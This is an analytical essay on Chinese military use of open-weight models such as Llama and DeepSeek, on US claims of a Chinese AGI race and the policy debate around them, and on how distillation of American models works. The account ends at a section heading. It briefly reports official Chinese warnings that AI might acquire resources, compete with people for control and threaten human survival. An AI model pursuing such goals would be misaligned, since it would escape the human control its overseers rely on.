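In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) set out to make a chatbot for open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available material such as news reports and websites. They thought existing language models invented too much to be used directly for this work, so they collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune LLaMA-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular purpose. It takes far less data and computing power than training a new model.

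Four of the six authors worked at civilian universities, three at the Beijing Institute of Technology and one at Minzu University. The other two came from separate institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. The authors acknowledge a grant from Beijing's municipal science foundation, and their article appeared in a journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology.

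News reports mixed up the versions of Llama. In the Reuters story *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*, Pomfret and Pang (2024) called the model Llama 2 and said Meta had released it in February 2023. Meta introduced the first Llama that month and Llama 2 in July. Since Zhang and colleagues write "LLaMA-13B", they almost certainly used the first generation, which was 16 months old when their article came out in June 2024.

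Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, used to train most models. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Chinese team was adding to a model that Meta had already trained on about a trillion tokens. Her doubt about what the team had achieved is more reasonable, because the records used to train ChatBIT were gathered from the internet and would have contained few secrets.

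The authors compared ChatBIT with one other model, Vicuna-13B, an American chatbot also built on Llama. ChatBIT won by between 1.6 and 3.2 points on four standard measures, one called BLEU and three versions of ROUGE. These measures compare the wording of an answer with that of a reference answer. The simplest version of ROUGE counts how many of the reference answer's words reappear. Suppose the reference answer is "the missile has a range of 300 kilometres":

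- "the missile has a range of 900 kilometres" repeats 7 of the 8 words and scores 88 percent, although it is wrong
- "it can hit targets 300 kilometres away" repeats 2 of the 8 words and scores 25 percent, although it is right

The scores therefore do not establish the paper's conclusion that ChatBIT is more accurate and reliable. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, gives an example that does concern accuracy. Asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT answered correctly and Vicuna did not. This result favours ChatBIT, but it is only one question, and the developers chose which examples to print.

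A much more impressive figure soon circulated. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model* credits ChatBIT with about 90 percent of the performance of GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. Cheung's account shows that the figure was for Vicuna. It was generous even for Vicuna, whose developers had claimed 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality and had used GPT-4 only as a judge.

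Zhang and colleagues did not say that any PLA unit was using ChatBIT. They wrote that they would later explore strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions. According to Cheung, they considered it ready to answer military questions and support operations, but they were judging their own product. A year later, RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) described ChatBIT as "designed to support military operations", which a reader could easily take to mean that it already did.

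Cheung found other military work on Llama. Researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to choose ways of jamming enemy radar, and reward scores rose by about 25 to 31 percent in a simulation. Researchers at NORINCO, a state arms company, tried Llama in simulated battles. These papers are stronger evidence than ChatBIT alone that Chinese defence researchers took a sustained interest in Llama, but they too describe only experiments.

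### Meta's reply and its new policy

Meta's terms forbade using Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized". But Meta could do little to enforce the terms, because it could not take back weights that people had already downloaded.

On 4 November Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, announced that Llama was available to American agencies working on defence and to their suppliers. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI and Strengthen Global Security* (Clegg, 2024) lists 14 partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Meta gave similar access to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*. Gizmodo noted that this departed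 from the policy Meta had just cited against the PLA.

Meta had probably been preparing the change before the Reuters report, although the dates suggest that it was reacting to it. Reuters published on a Friday and Clegg on the following Monday, which left very little time to line up 14 partners. Clegg also describes some of the partners' work as under way. Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents, and Lockheed Martin had built Llama into its own AI system. Scale AI, a contractor in which Meta had invested, was fine-tuning Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities.

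Reuters asked Meta for comment before publishing the story, so Meta may have brought its announcement forward. No public record gives the date of the decision. Drafts or contracts from before November would show whether ChatBIT affected the policy or only its timing.

Clegg argues that China and other competitors are investing heavily in their own open models, and that one open model will eventually become a world standard, as the operating systems Linux and Android did. He wants that standard to be American. He mentions neither ChatBIT nor the PLA, and his judgement about Chinese industry does not depend on the military's use of Llama.

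Meta also had a commercial reason to make the announcement. Officials in Washington were debating whether companies should publish powerful models, and ChatBIT was a convenient example for opponents. If American forces came to depend on Llama, Congress would find it harder to restrict the model. Fortune (2024) read Clegg's post mainly as an attempt to present Meta's version of open AI as the correct one.

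### American claims about DeepSeek

Chinese companies soon offered the PLA strong open-weight models of their own. In June 2025, five months after DeepSeek released R1, an anonymous senior State Department official told Reuters that the company had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The official said this support went "above and beyond open-source access" and included technology services to PLA research institutions. As evidence, the official said procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times.

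NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, which carries the Reuters story, adds that Reuters could not verify the procurement data. DeepSeek did not answer questions about its privacy practices or its chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries did not comment. The United States had not put DeepSeek on a trade blacklist at that point. In October, Taipei Times (2025) published a Reuters review of hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records, in which Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders that referred to DeepSeek and one that referred to Qwen, Alibaba's model family. Neither DeepSeek nor China's defence ministry responded. Their silence is poor evidence either way, since a Chinese company has little to gain from discussing the PLA with a foreign news agency.

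Other researchers have since confirmed that PLA units want DeepSeek's models. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports dozens of procurement documents over six months for tools based on these models. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes requests to use DeepSeek for translating documents, analysing flight paths, controlling groups of unmanned vehicles and supporting "psychological attack".

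It is harder to show that DeepSeek helped. Its models are open-weight, so a PLA supplier can install one without telling DeepSeek. The Jamestown Foundation found that private firms had won most of the contracts. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which sells computing equipment based on Huawei chips. A notice that names DeepSeek is therefore no better evidence of DeepSeek's consent than ChatBIT was of Meta's.

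The State Department official may have had evidence of direct help, such as a contract or a record of DeepSeek engineers working at a PLA institute, but has not published any. Even a contract would leave some doubt about whether DeepSeek helped "willingly", because Chinese law requires companies to hand over data when the government asks.

In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, raised the question of consent in relation to an American supplier, the chipmaker Nvidia. *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) reports on his letter, which said that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical assistance. The reported military use came later, and helping DeepSeek improve its models does not establish that Nvidia knew or approved of what another user would do with them.

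The best public evidence of contact between a Chinese developer and the military concerns a different company, Zhipu. Two House committees reported in November 2026 that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) says the committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The committees also cited a notice specifying DeepSeek for a cyber training facility, but identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

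### What the evidence can prove

The table grades each piece of evidence on whether the PLA used a model, whether the developer agreed, and what the Chinese state intends.

| Evidence | Use by the PLA | Developer's consent | State intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT article by Zhang and colleagues | Strong for research, none for operations | None; Meta's terms forbade it | Weak; two military institutes took part |
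| Procurement notices naming DeepSeek | Strong that units wanted it, weak that they received it | None; suppliers could download it | Moderate that the PLA wants language models, weak on what it would do with them |
| Unnamed official's statement about DeepSeek | Weak without the records | Potentially strong, but unsupported in public | Weak |
| Visits to Zhipu | None | Weak to moderate | Weak |

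A contractor's claim to have delivered a product would be stronger evidence of use than a notice. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, relies on a contractor's claim to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for open-source intelligence when judging that the PLA is "likely" using DeepSeek for intelligence work. Haver warns that companies selling such tools have an incentive to exaggerate how well the tools work. A company might also exaggerate who its customers are.

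The evidence is weakest on state intent, because language models have many uses and American forces use them for similar work. PLA authors also disagree about whether DeepSeek is suitable for military use. Some complain that its V3 model sometimes recommends overly aggressive target assignments, and others worry that open software will leak data or be easier for an enemy to manipulate.

### Do open weights arm rivals?

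ChatBIT shows that open weights can help a rival. Its developers got Meta's expensively trained model for free and only had to adapt it. Cheung concludes that open models need stronger oversight. McFaul and Bresnick, looking at later evidence, would instead keep advanced American chips from China, because Chinese companies used them to train many of the models the PLA wants.

Withholding American weights would now deny the PLA much less than it would have in 2023. In a December 2024 patent application described by Haver, a team led by ChatBIT co-author Geng Guotong discussed using Qwen and other Chinese models as well as Llama. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Qwen and its derivatives were the largest model family on the site.

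The PLA can also use American models indirectly, through Chinese models built on them. McFaul and Bresnick found that a PLA laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips in May 2025 for research using "DeepSeek-70B" and a Qwen model. DeepSeek's best-known model of that size is a retrained version of Meta's Llama, so the laboratory was probably planning to use a model derived from Llama.

Keeping weights secret does not stop this entirely. NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI* describes a PLA unit that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a closed model, to summarise military source code and then trained a Chinese model on the summaries. But a company that runs its own model can monitor and block users, which Meta cannot do once someone has downloaded Llama.

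### Must one's own forces have them too?

The second lesson is that if the PLA has Llama, American forces must have it as well. This does not follow from the first. Suppose a language model would save American forces work worth 10 units and cost 4 to adopt, while the PLA's use of a similar model would harm the United States by 7:

- if the PLA does not use one, adopting gives 10 − 4 = 6, and not adopting gives 0
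- if the PLA does use one, adopting gives 10 − 4 − 7 = −1, and not adopting gives −7

Adopting the model is better for American forces by 6 whether or not the PLA uses it, so the PLA's choice shouldn't affect theirs. If the model were worth only 2 to them, adopting it would be a mistake either way. The PLA's use matters only if it changes what American forces gain from adopting the model, for example if they have to analyse intelligence faster because their opponent does. That may be true of some military AI, but ChatBIT isn't evidence of it, because nobody has shown that a PLA unit used it.

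A military may also have reason to study a model that a rival is experimenting with, so that it understands the model's weaknesses. This requires testing the model, but not relying on it to plan operations.

ChatBIT supports a narrower argument for Meta's decision. Meta could enforce its ban on military use against Lockheed Martin but not against the Academy of Military Science, so the ban mainly restricted the armed forces that Meta was willing to supply. This is a good reason to drop the ban, provided Meta has no other objection to military work. However, Meta could have licensed Llama to the Pentagon without offering it to everyone else, so the argument doesn't support continuing to publish the weights.

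## Whether China is racing to artificial general intelligence

Some American officials and advisers claim that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as good as people or better at nearly all mental work. They have used this claim to argue for a crash programme in the United States and against any slowdown. It is a larger claim than those about ChatBIT and the procurement notices, which concern what the PLA might do with existing models.

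People who say this may mean any of three things, and they often run them together:

- Chinese companies want to build AGI.
- The Chinese government has made AGI a priority.
- China would keep going if the United States paused.

Chinese companies might want AGI even if the government mainly wants better factories. The government might also refuse to restrain those companies during an American pause, even without an AGI programme of its own.

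### The Commission's recommendation

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress set up in 2000 to advise it, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The Commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. It did not say how much the programme should cost.

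The recommendation comes first in the list that opens the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its annual report. The chapter has a long section on AI, but the Commission never mentions AGI in it and gives no evidence that China is racing to build it. The nearest thing is evidence of Chinese ambition in AI generally:

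| What the Commission reports | What it says about AGI |
|---|---|
| The State Council's 2017 plan to lead in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030 | China wants to lead in AI as a whole |
| Premier Li Qiang's "AI+" initiative to combine digital technology with the rest of the economy | China wants to apply AI widely |
| Over $150 billion of state-led investment in chips from 2014 to early 2024, and a further $47.5 billion fund | AGI would need chips, but so do phones, cars and weapons |
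| A target of 50 percent more national computing power between 2023 and 2025 | Little, since the total is spread across many data centres and users |
| About 50 companies developing AI models by June 2024 | Many companies want strong models |
| More than 2,000 new undergraduate AI programmes since 2018, and 48 exchanges for trading data | China is preparing for AI of every kind |
| 119 AI-related contracts among almost 2,000 that the PLA awarded in part of 2020 | The PLA wanted drones and surveillance |

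A country would probably do most of these things whether it was racing to AGI or wanted AI for economic growth and for its army, so the list does not show which aim it has.

Some of the Commission's other findings are evidence against a race. Chinese regulators require companies to test a chatbot on 20,000 to 70,000 questions before release, and to submit thousands more that it will refuse to answer. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, complained in July 2024 that China had too many language models and that they wasted computing power. At least 16 local governments were handing out coupons for cheap processing at state-run data centres, where they had pooled scarce advanced chips. A government racing to AGI would probably have given those chips to one or two of its best laboratories instead.

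The Commission also left out better evidence for its case. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to its risks. The phrase is the usual Chinese term for AGI, though it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would include an ordinary chatbot. One sentence in a meeting record shows that the leadership had noticed the subject, but it is far from evidence of a crash programme.

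The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission may have seen secret evidence. Its *2025 Executive Summary* (2025) states that it receives classified briefings and reports some of what it learns only in classified form. Its public evidence for 2024 came partly from six hearings with 59 expert witnesses, according to its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024). The Commission was publicly asking Congress to pay for the programme, so it could at least have stated that classified evidence supported the programme.

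### Helberg's claim and the replies

One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, did make the claim outright, telling Reuters on the day of publication that "China is racing towards AGI" and that Americans had to take the Chinese "extremely seriously". *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, the Reuters story by Tong, identifies him as a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the US military. The story includes no evidence for the claim and no response from anyone who doubted it.

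Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, replied the same day in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He had found only a handful of references to AGI in the Commission's 793 pages, all in the recommendations. Helberg did not answer his request for comment. Lovely added that he was not asserting that China had no such plans, only that the Commission would presumably have printed any solid evidence it had.

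Lovely also criticised the Commission's definition of AGI. The Commission described systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, then added that they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equalled people would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, so Congress would not know when its programme had succeeded. He also pointed to technical errors, including a description of OpenAI as "a closed model". These errors suggest that nobody with a technical background checked the chapter closely, but they are not evidence about what China wants.

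Lovely's argument from the State Council's 2017 plan is weaker. He compared the plan's 2030 target for the core AI industry, 1 trillion yuan, with a commercial forecast of about $155 billion for the Chinese AI market that year. He concluded that the government wanted normal industrial growth, not the economic transformation that AGI would be expected to bring. But a sales target from 2017 is little evidence of technical ambitions seven years later. China's industry ministry also expected the core AI industry to have passed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to ECNS's *AI push moves innovation into everyday life* (2026). On that official count, China would have met the 2030 target about five years early.

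The best-known reply to Lovely came from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, who largely agreed with him. Gwern relayed a report from the physicist Steve Hsu, who had met investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing and found no interest in an AI arms race. Hsu's contacts expected to copy whatever the Americans proved possible and sell it more cheaply, and nobody wanted to spend a billion dollars on a single training run without explicit backing from the top leadership. This was an unexpected report from Hsu, who had long predicted that China would overtake the West in technology. Still, it rests on one traveller's conversations in 2024, and officials who knew of a secret programme would not have told him about it.

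Gwern then asked what the United States would do if it built AGI a year before China. The Chinese leadership would know that AGI was possible and would start a crash programme of its own, helped by whatever it could steal or imitate. The United States would have a year to sabotage that programme, negotiate, or do nothing, and Gwern thought the advocates of racing had no plan for any of these. An advocate could answer that a year is long enough to build defences or bargain from strength, but the Commission did not make that argument. It asked for American leadership in AGI without explaining how the country should use it.

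### The Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

The programme was still only a proposal three months later, when Axios (2025) interviewed Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair, and Michael Kuiken, another commissioner. The Trump administration then adopted some of the reasoning behind the proposal, but not its goal.

The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. Like the Commission, the administration assumed that the United States and its rivals were in a single contest for dominance and that the winner would gain economically and militarily. It proposed to win by removing regulations, speeding up permits for data centres and selling American AI to allies, but the plan did not set a goal of building AGI. Helberg had told Reuters that faster permits were one way the government could help. But AI companies were also asking for them, so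 the overlap does not show that the Commission influenced the plan.

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The order told the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, and to use the platform to train scientific models and AI agents that could help with experiments. The intended uses include nuclear fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. The order refers to a race for technological dominance, so it shares the Commission's premise as well as its comparison to the Manhattan Project. But the Commission wanted to buy a general system from private companies, whereas the Genesis Mission is meant to speed up research in particular sciences. The order provided no new money, because only Congress can appropriate funds.

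The Department of Energy had wanted something similar before the Commission reported. By July 2024 it was promoting a programme called FASST, which would have used its laboratories, data and supercomputers to develop AI for science and national security. The idea therefore cannot have come from a belief that China was racing to AGI, though that belief may have helped the department get a presidential order for it.

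### What technology companies gained from the race story

The Commission's programme would have paid leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and some of them were making the same case. A week before the Commission's report, OpenAI published a blueprint for American AI strategy and called for more government funding. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told a Washington think tank that the United States faced a "compute gap", a phrase that reminded Lovely of the missile gap.

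Companies have cited the Chinese threat when lobbying on many other issues. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg went into a Senate hearing prepared to answer calls to break up Facebook by saying that this would strengthen Chinese companies, according to his notes, which a photographer captured. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI companies from state laws and to preserve their right to train on copyrighted material. It warned that the race was effectively over if Chinese developers could use such material and American ones could not. Arbel and Tokson found that lobbyists used the same reasoning to argue for the ten-year moratorium on state regulation.

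These requests have little in common except that each would save or earn the companies money. Zuckerberg's notes also predate any serious public discussion of a Chinese AGI programme. Together, these facts are good evidence that companies use the race to justify policies they already want. They do not show that the companies are wrong about China, because an executive can sincerely hold a belief and also profit from it. But a company's statement about Chinese intentions should count for little without evidence, and Helberg offered none.

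### What Chinese companies say they want

Leading Chinese companies say they want AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described it as his company's aim since 2023. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a company conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and the final goal was superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In January 2026, the developer Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next, with speakers from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI.

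Some Chinese AI developers have also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post (jacquesthibs, 2026), reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". In jacquesthibs's view, Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Wu is an exception, at least in his public speech.

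Talk of AGI also attracts investors and engineers, and Zhipu had recently listed its shares when it held the summit. How the companies spend their money is better evidence, and the speakers in Beijing were fairly candid about it. In ChinaTalk's translation of the discussion, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Tencent's Yao Shunyu says that Chinese researchers prefer safer problems. He is confident that they could reproduce a method within months once someone has shown that it works. But he says few would take on long-term memory or continual learning (a model's ability to keep learning after training), because nobody knows whether these can be made to work. Yao thinks that the economy, the business environment and the culture all discourage such risks. He also wonders whether China can make its own lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, because it might otherwise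 run short of computing power.

Yao had worked at OpenAI, so he could compare the two countries directly. His account matches what Hsu heard in 2024. Chinese companies want AGI, and several are trying to build it, but they have mostly followed methods that American companies tried first.

### What the government has made a priority

Chinese government plans focus mainly on using AI across the economy. In August 2025 the State Council issued an "AI Plus" policy. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (*Коммунисты и ИИ*, 2026), the policy aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 percent penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan named future industries including quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and "embodied" AI, which means robots and other machines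 that act in the physical world. ECNS's account of the list does not include AGI.

*The intelligent economy* (2026), published on 26 November in People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper, has the same emphasis. Its examples of progress are smart cars, factory robots, driverless mining trucks and a new language model that attracts developers worldwide.

In March 2026 the Commission itself published a paper describing this strategy, in which Luong argues that China gains data by using AI throughout its manufacturing and can use that data to improve its industrial systems. Open models reduce the computing power a factory needs, so the advantage depends less and less on the most advanced chips. American limits on training could therefore succeed and still leave China with a lead in industry. If this is right, a Manhattan Project for AGI would address a different challenge from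 the one China poses.

None of this proves the government is indifferent to AGI. Better general models would also be more useful in factories, and a secret programme would not appear in a five-year plan. Xi Jinping visited a Shanghai centre for developers of large models in April 2025, and he has said AI will determine whether China can compete globally. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a senior official described AI as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States.

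Chinese laboratories are short of chips, so a serious state programme to build AGI would have to divert chips, as well as money, from other uses. It would need to bring together large numbers of chips, the electricity to run them, and many of the country's best researchers. Analysts of the missile gap reasoned that a force of 500 missiles would leave traces, and so would a programme of this size. Intelligence agencies could look for a laboratory that suddenly received far more chips than its business needed, or for leading researchers who stopped publishing. No public source has reported either. The available evidence suggests that the Chinese state wants to lead in AI, pays attention to AGI, and has given priority to deployment.

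### The *Qiushi* article

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned of an "intelligence explosion", a term that usually means a rapid rise in AI capability as AI systems improve their successors. jacquesthibs reports that the journal said AI might then develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

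China's cyberspace regulator had already raised similar dangers in the 2025 edition of its safety framework, warning that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire resources on its own and compete with people for control. The *Qiushi* article brought this concern to party officials, the journal's main readers.

Observers disagree about what the *Qiushi* article means. Some Chinese readers take the term in the looser sense of a "burst" of intelligence. Others think the article expresses the journal's view and does not signal a change of policy. It appeared three days before Xi met Trump, which might suggest it was written partly for Americans, but the journal normally comes out on the 1st and 16th of each month.

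The article makes one part of Hsu's account look out of date, because people close to the leadership no longer treat very powerful AI as an American fantasy. That change could lead them to hold back or to race, since an official who believes in an intelligence explosion has reason both to prevent one and to make sure a rival does not get there first. *Qiushi* did not call for AI development to slow down.

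### Two accounts of the meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The next day Trump told reporters that they had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" for AI, and said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also mentioned keeping humans involved in military decisions.

China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs, so Beijing has not publicly committed itself to anything an outsider could check. Most of what the public knows about what Xi accepted comes from the American side, which did not say what a guardrail would be. The term could mean anything from a ban on certain experiments to an occasional exchange of safety reports. Governments often publish different accounts of a summit, so the brief Chinese text does not mean that Trump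 invented the agreement.

The meeting is therefore weak evidence about either country's plans for AGI. Xi had said in July that AI must always remain under human control, and in the same speech he criticised countries that put their own security above others'. Mint interprets this criticism as an attack on American chip controls. Xi can want guardrails and still want China to catch up. Trump's position was similar, since he had promised in September that the United States would keep its lead.

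### Would China continue if America paused?

The usual argument against an American slowdown assumes that Chinese laboratories would continue at their present speed. Because they are only months behind, the argument goes, they would soon overtake American ones. An authoritarian government would then have the most powerful AI, and the world would be no safer, because that government would have taken the risks that the United States had declined. On this view, the United States could slow down only if China agreed to do the same and could prove that it was doing so.

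Engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told Mint's reporters that they still trailed the Americans by months or more, and some said an existential threat seemed distant. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggested that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things because their models are more advanced. The reporters concluded that China would not slow down while the United States refined its own technology.

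But these people were describing what China would do while it was behind. If China is hurrying in order to catch up, it would have less reason to hurry once it had done so, and its engineers would by then be working with the kind of models that alarmed the Americans. They might become more cautious, or they might enjoy being in front. Chinese officials have said nothing in public that shows which would happen.

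In December 2026 ChinaTalk published an analysis of how fast Chinese laboratories could advance without American ones to follow, rather than of what China intends. The author compares them to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to face less wind. Chinese laboratories can train on the outputs of American models, buy specialised training data after the price has fallen, and copy techniques that someone else has paid to test. The author estimates that China is currently six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages.

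#### If the United States limited computing power

In one of the analysis's two scenarios, American companies face a limit on what they put into their models, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate research. The analysis cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, and that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power used for the last one, so a large cut in computing power delays progress less than one might expect.

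A rough calculation makes this clearer. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same amount of time, it is worth about 3.25 months. Before counting what China gains by following, the American lead would be:

- 13 months with 16 times as much computing power, as now
- 9.75 months if American laboratories gave up half of theirs
- 6.5 months if they gave up three quarters

If Chinese laboratories kept closing about half of the gap by following the leaders, giving up half the computing power would reduce the actual lead from 6.5 months to just under 5 months. This agrees with the author's conclusion that such limits would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

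The calculation covers a single cut in American computing power. If that power then stayed fixed while China's doubled every year, the lead would shrink by another 3.25 months annually. A complete halt would shrink the lead even more, because Chinese laboratories would eventually reach the level at which the Americans had stopped. This would probably take them longer than seven months, since they would have no new American work to follow. The analysis therefore supports slowing down much more than it supports a long pause.

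#### If American companies delayed their releases

In the other scenario, American companies keep developing models at the same speed but test them for longer before release. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it at once, and a Chinese laboratory that learns from it catches up in August. If the company instead holds the model back until July, a Chinese laboratory that depended entirely on the release would catch up the following February. The public would still see a gap of seven months, but the Chinese laboratory would have matched the model 13 months after the American company finished it.

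Real Chinese laboratories depend only partly on American releases, so the effect would be smaller. Spies could steal an unreleased model, and researchers talk to one another. A longer wait might also push Chinese companies into the original research they now avoid. If Yao is right that they are reluctant to take risks, they would find this hard, but he attributed this reluctance partly to business conditions, which can change.

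Both scenarios rest on uncertain numbers. The lead of about seven months is based on models' release dates, but American companies often hold back their best models for months, so the author adds two months as a personal estimate. How much Chinese laboratories gain by following American ones is even harder to measure. If they gain only two months, most of the case for delaying releases disappears, though the calculations about computing power would still hold.

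According to the analysis, a slowdown would also cost American companies income, though that income would not necessarily go to Chinese companies. This gives the American companies a financial reason to emphasise China, regardless of whether China would overtake them.

American companies could supply some of the missing evidence without an agreement with Beijing. If several of them delayed their releases by a few months, analysts could compare the next Chinese models with the earlier trend. Slower Chinese progress would support the view that China depends on following American companies, while an unchanged pace would strengthen the usual argument against an American slowdown.

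## Claims that Chinese models were trained on American ones

Outsiders cannot see how a laboratory trains its models, so they have to infer how much Chinese developers gain from American models. Since January 2025, American companies and officials have accused a growing number of Chinese developers of distillation, training one model on another's outputs. They have used the accusation to explain how China caught up with fewer chips, and to argue for further restricting its access to chips.

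### DeepSeek's cost and chip figures

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and people in Washington asked how it had come close to OpenAI's o1 for about $6 million. As Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* recalls, many called the release a Sputnik moment. The figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model that it turned into R1 by further training. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy American export rules, and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for each:

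2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 is an estimate of what the final training run would have cost on rented chips. DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and it also excludes salaries and the purchase of chips. It is therefore not comparable to an American laboratory's whole budget.

The number of chips was also in dispute. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, said that month he understood DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, a faster chip that American rules kept out of China. He gave no evidence, and his company sold training data to DeepSeek's American competitors. Both figures could be right, because a company can own 50,000 chips and use 2,048 of them for one run. In February 2026 a senior US official said the US government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwells,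 Nvidia's fastest chips, but outsiders could check neither this claim nor Wang's.

In September 2026 three American agencies raised another objection, that the $5.6 million excluded the cost of data DeepSeek had obtained by distillation. The data itself would probably have cost little. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, would cost $30,000. The buyer saves more by not having to develop a model that can give such answers, because the American company has already paid for that.

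### How distillation works and what traces it leaves

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues formally introduced distillation in 2015 as a way to make small models that behave like large ones. The large model is the "teacher" and the small one the "student". In the original method, the student learns the probability the teacher gives to every possible answer. If the teacher thinks the capital of Australia is Canberra with 90 percent probability and Sydney with 8 percent, the student learns both numbers. A company distilling a rival's closed model usually sees only the written answer, so it works in a simpler way:

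1. It writes many prompts that call for the skill it wants, such as fixing faulty code.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers.
3. It discards bad answers, for example code that fails a test.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the rest.

The most valuable answers include the teacher model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it takes to reach a result. American companies now hide most of this text, so distillers try to recover it by asking the model to write out the reasoning behind an answer it has already given.

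Distillation is also an ordinary commercial technique. CNAS (2026) points out that OpenAI sells tools for it and that the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, used it to develop its open model Olmo 3. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models, so a Chinese company that uses them this way may be breaking a contract. Helen Toner, a specialist on Chinese AI, called it "a contractual violation" when summarising the American companies' conclusion for the Senate (Toner 2026). Whether it is also theft of intellectual property is unsettled.

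A finished student model contains no list of the texts it was trained on. Even when a model's output identifies it as ChatGPT, the cause may only be web pages in its training data. The company whose model supplied the answers has better evidence in its records, but that company is usually also the accuser.

### From OpenAI's suspicions to Anthropic's figures

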